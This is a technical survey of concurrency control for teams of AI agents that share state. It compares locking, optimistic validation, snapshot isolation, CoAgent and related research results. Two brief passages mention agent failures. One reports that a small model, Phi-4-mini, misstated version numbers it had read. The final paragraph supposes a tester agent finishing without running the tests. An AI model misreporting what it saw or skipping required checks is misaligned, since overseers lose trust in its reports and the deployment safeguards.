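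They also built a program that carries out the inferred order and calls a language model only when something goes wrong. It completed all six cloud tasks in 225 seconds, and the model processed 79,406 tokens, or pieces of text. An agent that used a model to plan each step completed four tasks, taking 2,580 seconds and 381,794 tokens. These figures don't include collecting the logs. Most of the saving comes from not calling the model at every step, so replaying one fixed sequence would probably save nearly as much. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the benefit of knowing which actions are independent.

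### The costs of the two errors

Declaring too little dependence makes the relation unsound, so that operators rely on reorderings that change the outcome, while declaring too much makes agents wait or repeat work unnecessarily. When Li and colleagues ran their program without a model to help, it failed in two of the six cloud tasks. In one case, it tried to set the rules for a security group that did not exist yet. A superfluous link would only have delayed a step. Most of BPOP's errors on Epigenomics were of this milder kind, with 20 superfluous links and 4 missing ones.

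How cautious operators should be depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that two actions are dependent, w the cost of an unnecessary wait, and m the cost of a missed dependency. Declaring the actions dependent costs (1 − p)w on average, and declaring them independent costs pm. It is therefore better to declare them dependent whenever

p > w / (w + m).

Li and colleagues chose BPOP's threshold of 1/3 because two actions, a and b, can be related in three ways: a first, b first or no order. By the formula above, 1/3 is right only if a missed dependency is twice as bad as an unnecessary wait. If deploying faulty code is a thousand times as bad as a short delay, the threshold should be about 0.1%.

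Operators can rarely be that certain from logs alone. It is safer to start by treating all pairs as dependent and declare a pair independent only if the footprints of the individual calls don't conflict. The other sources can then help find mistakes. If a tracer shows a call changing a file outside its declared footprint, the declaration is wrong. If two actions always occur in the same order although their footprints don't conflict, either the order is a habit or the footprints are incomplete. Operators can then try the opposite order in a test environment.

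## Restoring order among agents that share state

Agents whose actions conflict can work at the same time if the outcome is the same as if they had taken turns. Such runs are serialisable, and database researchers have developed ways to produce them since the 1970s. In database terms, each agent's task is a transaction, a group of actions treated as a unit. A transaction commits when its writes become final.

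### The precedence graph

The usual test for serialisability is to draw a precedence graph, with one node for each transaction. Lyu and colleagues list three reasons to draw an arrow from A to B:

- B read a value that A wrote.
- B overwrote a value that A wrote.
- B overwrote a value that A had read.

In each case, A must come before B in a serial order that matches the run. If the graph has no cycle, we can list the transactions so that every arrow points forwards. Running them in that order gives the same reads and final state. Such a run is conflict-serialisable. *HakiCC* (2026), a system in which language models design concurrency protocols for databases, uses this test to find errors in its own designs.

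The test can be stated in terms of traces. Two actions count as dependent if the same agent performs them or if their footprints conflict. A run is then conflict-serialisable exactly when its trace contains a serial log, in which each agent finishes before the next starts.

The test is slightly too strict. Suppose Editor and Tester both write to the same two files, their writes arrive in opposite orders, and Scanner then overwrites both files. The graph has a cycle between Editor and Tester, but no agent read what they wrote, so the outcome is the same as if all three had taken turns with Scanner last.

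### Two switches and three protocols

Suppose a project has one switch for nightly tests and one for nightly scans, and both are on. To save money, the operators tell Tester and Scanner to switch off their own nightly job if the other job is on. If the agents take turns, the second one finds the other job switched off and leaves its own on. If they work at the same time, this can happen:

1. Tester reads both switches and finds them on.
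2. Scanner reads both switches and finds them on.
3. Tester switches off the tests.
4. Scanner switches off the scans.

Now neither job runs. Tester read the scan switch before Scanner changed it, and Scanner read the test switch before Tester changed it, so the graph has a cycle.

Under **two-phase locking**, an agent takes a shared lock before it reads an item and an exclusive lock before it writes to it, waiting if another agent holds a conflicting lock. Several agents can hold shared locks on the same item, but an exclusive lock blocks all other agents' locks on it. In the version that Lyu and colleagues describe, agents keep all their locks until they commit. Here, both agents hold shared locks on both switches, so neither can get the exclusive lock it needs, and they deadlock. The system cancels one agent's work, say Scanner's, and lets Tester finish. When Scanner starts again, it finds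 the tests off and leaves the scans on.

Locking prevents cycles because an arrow from A to B means that A released a lock before B acquired it. Since A acquires no locks after releasing one, A finished acquiring its locks before B finished acquiring its own. In a cycle, A would have to finish acquiring its locks before it finished acquiring them, which is impossible.

**Optimistic validation** lets agents work without locks but keeps each agent's writes in a private buffer. When an agent tries to commit, the system checks whether another agent has overwritten anything that agent read since it read it. If so, the system discards the buffer and the agent starts again. Here, Tester commits first, Scanner fails the check, and Scanner leaves the scans on in its second attempt.

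**Snapshot isolation** gives each agent a fixed copy of the state as it was when the agent started. In the textbook version, an agent can commit unless another agent has written to the same item since then. Tester and Scanner write to different switches, so both commit and both jobs end up switched off. Database researchers call this write skew. Serialisable snapshot isolation adds a check for dangerous patterns of reads and writes, and would cancel one of the two transactions.

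### Why language models make these protocols expensive

Database transactions usually take milliseconds, whereas an agent may spend minutes reasoning between reading and writing. Locks make every other agent that needs the same item wait, while under optimistic validation one conflict can discard all the agent's work on the task.

Agents also read far more than they need. They search whole repositories and list every service on a cluster, so they lock too much or fail validation because of changes unrelated to their task.

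Irreversible effects cause a different problem. Locking has to undo the writes of an agent it cancels, but some effects, such as a sent email, can't be undone. Optimistic validation has to hold writes back until the agent commits, but an agent that is repairing a live cluster has to see the effect of one change before it can choose the next, so its writes can't wait in a buffer.

Snapshot isolation needs a copy of the state, which is easy to make for files but often impossible for a live cluster or an outside service. The copy also becomes more outdated the longer the model thinks. Coding teams do something similar when each agent works on its own copy of the code and merges it afterwards. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where one agent writes code that calls a function while another agent renames the function. The agents change different files, so a merge that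 checks only for overlapping lines finds no conflict, but the program no longer works.

Separate copies can still be better than no isolation. Yang and colleagues cite results for a system called CAID, which scored 63.3% with separate copies and a check at merging but 55.5% without isolation. A single agent scored 57.2%, so adding agents helped only when they were isolated.

### Checking whether a change matters

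Optimistic validation restarts an agent after any change to what it read, even a harmless one. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. In one case, an agent plans to publish a data snapshot that has passed validation. Before it does, another program either adds an audit entry or marks the validation as failed. Both changes raise the record's version number, but only the failed validation makes publishing unsafe.

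They tested 16 infrastructure operations on a PostgreSQL database and compared three checks at the moment of writing:

| What the check requires | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the whole system has changed | 100% |
| The record has the same version as when the agent read it | 80% |
| The conditions for the action are still true | 0% |

None of the checks allowed an unsafe write when the declared conditions covered the hazard. But the third check missed all five extra hazards, which the conditions did not cover. Checking conditions therefore protects only against the hazards they cover, whereas a version check also catches changes to the same record that the conditions omit.

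The version number has to come from the system's own record of the read. When the check used the number the model wrote in its request, unsafe writes occurred in 4.9% of decisions across three small models. In 43.7% of its requests, one of these models, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version.

### CoAgent fixes the order at launch

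CoAgent, the system of Lyu and colleagues, lets the model judge whether a change matters. It gives each agent a rank at launch and makes the outcome match a serial run in that order. The agents all work at the same time under these rules:

1. **Reads follow the ranks.** An agent sees writes by lower-ranked agents and its own, but not those of higher-ranked agents, even if they have already taken effect.
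2. **Writes take effect at once.** Before a tool changes anything, it saves what it would need to undo the change. Before deleting a database, for example, it saves a copy.
3. **Late writes go in their proper place.** If a lower-ranked agent writes to something after a higher-ranked one, CoAgent undoes the higher-ranked write, applies the late one, and then reapplies the first. If the higher-ranked agent simply replaced the whole value, CoAgent only records the late write.
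4. **Agents learn about relevant changes.** If a lower-ranked agent changes something that a higher-ranked one has already read, CoAgent sends the higher-ranked agent the new value. That agent decides whether the change affects its plan, and repairs only the actions that depended on the old value.
5. **Irreversible actions wait.** An agent can send an email or make a payment only after all lower-ranked agents have committed.

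Notifications have to go in one direction, from lower-ranked agents to higher-ranked ones. Suppose x and y are both 8, and one agent sets x to half of y while another sets y to half of x. If each agent corrected its value whenever the other changed, they would keep halving forever. If only the higher-ranked agent is notified, the lower-ranked agent sets x to 4 and is finished. The other may first set y to 4, but after learning that x has changed, it sets y to 2 and stops. Running the agents one at a time in rank order gives the same result.

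CoAgent uses saved copies of files, where it can, to make each read return the right result. For things it can't copy, such as a list of running programs, it records the result of the read after every change. If neither method works, it temporarily undoes the higher-ranked writes.

### What CoAgent assumes

Lyu and colleagues prove that the final state matches a serial run in rank order, given three assumptions:

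- Each agent would succeed if it ran alone from a suitable starting state.
- Agents act only through registered tools with correct footprints, and deal with notifications before their next action.
- An agent that receives a notification correctly judges whether it matters and repairs everything it affects.

The last assumption relies on a model's judgement where ordinary databases use mechanical checks, so the proof doesn't cover mistakes in that judgement. In the experiments, an agent misjudged a notification in 5 of 100 runs. Lyu and colleagues used a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and expect better models to make fewer mistakes. But a team that completed 20 similar runs, each with an independent 5% risk, would have a 64% chance of at least one mistake.

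### Speed, cost and correctness

Lyu and colleagues compared five methods on their ten pairs of conflicting tasks, running each pair ten times with each method. Five pairs were simulated office tasks and five were repairs on a live cluster. The table also gives times for the pair in which an agent copied a faulty image to a canary.

| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | Tokens compared with taking turns | Canary case | Main problem across the ten pairs |
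|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 1 | 1 | 50.2 s | No concurrency |
| No coordination | about 1.5 | about 1 | 31.8 s, wrong result | 87% of runs ended in a wrong state |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | substantially more | 53.1 s | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Optimistic validation | 0.93 | 1.83 | 63.7 s | 0.95 restarts per run |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | 32.8 s | 5% of runs had a misjudged notification |

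Locking and optimistic validation made the results much more reliable but lost nearly all the benefit of having agents work at the same time. In the canary case, optimistic validation threw away about 32 seconds of work. With CoAgent, the agent preparing the canary learned of the new image, changed only that setting and kept the rest of its work. The repair took 6.4 seconds.

The gains from CoAgent would be smaller in a team whose agents rarely use the same state. The experiment involved only two agents at a time. A larger team would have more notifications to judge, and irreversible actions would have to wait for more agents.

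CoAgent needs tools with known footprints, which a general command line doesn't provide. A separate agent called ToolSmith therefore inspects the system and builds such tools on request. Starting with none, it built 25 tools over 71 cluster tasks. Agents using these tools completed 63 tasks, while agents using the command line directly completed 45. The agents with tools also took 80% as long and cost 86% as much to run. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the tool list, which showed the agents what kinds of faults to look for, so it is a benefit of better tools rather than of concurrency control.

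### Khan's five levels

Operators may not need full protection against every kind of interference. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, defines five levels, each of which keeps the protections of the level before it and removes one more anomaly:

| Level | Anomaly removed | Method | Tests in addition to the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | No coordination | Live agents |
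| L1 | Stale generation | Locks, or a check of everything the agent read | Live agents |
| L2 | Causal cascade | Retracting an action also retracts whatever relied on it | Replays of 600 live sessions |
| L3 | Tool-effect reordering | Effects occur in the order of the calls | Artificial schedules, and real call orders with simulated tools |
| L4 | Phantom tool | The call uses or rechecks the tool definition that the agent saw | Artificial schedules |

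The order of the levels is partly a matter of taste, since four anomalies can be removed in 24 different orders. Split view has no level, because it falls outside Khan's main model.

A consistent snapshot is not enough for L1. The values that an agent read must also be unchanged when it writes.

This makes each operation behave as if reading, thinking and writing happened at the moment of writing. But a task may consist of several operations. An agent can list the services in one operation and repair them in another, and L1 doesn't rule out changes to the list in between. A run can therefore reach L1 without being serialisable at the level of whole tasks.

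Khan used Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs, to check 274 proof obligations. These obligations cover programs that detect the first four anomalies and methods that prevent them. The proofs assume, among other things, that the programming language's locks work as specified.

They don't depend on Khan's assumption that generation is deterministic, meaning that the same input always leads to the same output. Khan needs this assumption only to judge whether a stale read mattered. Some workflow systems satisfy it by recording model outputs and reusing them when replaying a run.

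In all 120 sessions with a retracted plan, the L2 system removed the result based on that plan, but this left those sessions without a result. For L3, running LangGraph's calls one at a time kept the intended order in all 33 turns with several calls.

### What protection costs

Khan measured the cost of L1 in 1,800 sessions with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Locking made little difference to costs in two of the three workloads. In the third, where three agents handled a support ticket in stages, it multiplied costs by about 1.6 with GPT-4o and by up to 2.3 with Claude.

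Serialisable snapshot isolation showed no clear overhead in those sessions. A more sensitive comparison of matched GPT-4o sessions found that it used about 8% more tokens in one workload, where a planner and an executor took turns. That study triggered restarts at random in 5% of commits, so it doesn't show how often real conflicts would occur.

These overheads look much lower than the 1.83 times that Lyu and colleagues found for optimistic validation. One reason is that their tasks nearly always conflicted. In another experiment, Khan varied the number of conflicts and found that each restart added about as much overhead as one extra generation. Another reason is that Khan's systems sometimes dropped conflicting work instead of redoing it. In a workload where an editor and a reviewer changed the same document, both locking and snapshot isolation used few tokens but discarded the reviewer's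 change in every session.

Khan also tested a weaker form of snapshot isolation that checks what an agent read only if the agent writes something. It missed stale reads in 3% of the support-ticket sessions. In these, one agent read an old version of the ticket and passed its conclusion to the next agent without writing to the shared memory, so the check skipped its reads. Like happens-before, isolation can therefore miss influence through a channel that it doesn't cover.

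### Evidence, policy and authority

A database can only protect the data it stores. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that reads stock levels, checks a supplier's certificate and the spending policy, and relies on a manager's approval. If the supplier loses its certificate or the manager withdraws the approval while the agent is processing this information, a serialisable database would still accept the order.

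He and Yu propose a stronger condition called cognitive serialisability. The committed actions must have a serial order, and for each action there must be a moment at which everything the agent relied on, including data, evidence, policy and authority, was still unchanged. All of it must then remain valid until the action is final.

A weaker version allows changes if the action is still acceptable under all the new values taken together. Suppose a company has outstanding orders of 20, a limit of 100 and a new order of 60. The new order is still acceptable if outstanding orders rise to 35, or if the limit falls to 85. If both happen, the total of 95 exceeds the new limit of 85, which checking each change separately would miss.

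Outside services have to cooperate. For example, the service that issues certificates must guarantee that it won't withdraw this one until the order is final. If it never receives the outcome, it has to keep that guarantee indefinitely. Tester needed the same kind of freeze when Deployer had to be sure that no failure existed.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 28 prepared histories, running each one 100 times. In the histories where the policy changed or someone withdrew authority, PostgreSQL's serialisable mode accepted the outdated action every time. The prototype added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per commit, which is negligible compared with a model's inference time.

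He and Yu report that the prototype handled all 28 histories correctly, but one result contradicts their rule. In that history, the limit is 80, the outstanding orders total 45 and the new order is 60. The weaker version accepted the new order in every run, and He and Yu count this as correct, although it brings the total to 105, which is over the limit. Either the test or its description contains an error, so the perfect score is not reliable evidence that the weaker version works.

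### Agent transactions

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) treats everything an agent does for a task as a transaction. The transaction is a finite series of steps, each consisting of the model's input, the action it takes and the response. It commits only if the result passes validation. Otherwise, the system undoes the transaction's effects or compensates for them.

Sun and colleagues choose a form of isolation to suit the agents' relationship:

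- Independent agents get separate resources and permissions.
- Agents that build something together work on separate branches and merge them regularly.
- Agents that compete to solve the same problem work in separate environments, and the system keeps the best result.

This is more flexible than serialisability but guarantees less. The outcome only has to be one that the chosen policy permits, and a policy of regular merging can permit the broken function call that Yang and colleagues describe. Validation also relies partly on the model's confidence in its own output, which may be high even when the output is wrong. Sun and colleagues report a 10.6% improvement over existing agents on data-analysis tasks, but their system changes exploration, validation and memory as well as isolation, so the result doesn't show how much isolation contributed.

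### Serialisable runs that break the deployment rule

Isolation doesn't replace rules about order. In the log

e d t s,

Editor, Deployer, Tester and Scanner run one at a time, in that order. The log is serial and therefore serialisable, but Deployer deploys the code before Tester and Scanner have checked it.

The opposite is also possible. Suppose Tester and Scanner each add a line to a release report by reading the whole report and writing back a longer version. Let r_T and w_T be Tester's read and write, and r_S and w_S be Scanner's. The log

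e t s r_T r_S w_T w_S d

complies with the deployment rule, since both checks come after the edit and before the deployment. But Scanner's write replaces Tester's, so the report contains only the scan. If the agents had taken turns, it would contain both lines. The run is not serialisable.

Serialisability requires only that a run be equivalent to any one serial order. It may even treat a forbidden order as equivalent to a permitted one. If Deployer never reads the test and scan results, the checks and the deployment all read the code and write to different places. Their footprints don't conflict, so a precedence graph has no arrow between Deployer and either checker. Judged by footprints alone, the forbidden order e d t s is equivalent to the permitted order e t s d.

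### Combining isolation with rules about order

Operators who want both guarantees should declare two actions independent only if their footprints don't conflict and swapping them never changes a rule's verdict. All logs of a trace then lead to the same state and receive the same verdict. If one of those logs is serial and complies with the rules, the original run was serialisable and also complied.

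They also have to choose the right size for a transaction. Suppose Tester finds a bug, Editor fixes it and Tester tests again. If all of Tester's work counts as one transaction, it has to come both before and after the fix, so the run can't be serialisable. Making each test run its own transaction avoids this problem. Isolation then protects each test, fix or deployment from interference, and the ordering rules govern their sequence.

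An ordering rule should be checked in the same transaction as the action it permits, so that Editor can't change the code between the check and the deployment. Deployer's transaction can read the current version, the test result and the scan result, and commit only if all three are still valid. For a change inside a single database record, this can be one conditional write of the kind Zheng and colleagues tested. Conditions stored in other records or services need a lock or a promise that lasts until the deployment finishes.

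With CoAgent, operators could rank Deployer last, but if the deployment tool can undo its work, CoAgent may still let Deployer act early and correct the result later. The final state would match the intended order, but untested code would have been live in the meantime, which breaks the rule. To prevent this, the operators would have to register deployment as irreversible, so that it waits for the other agents to commit. They would still need the deployment rule itself, because Tester can finish its task without running the tests.
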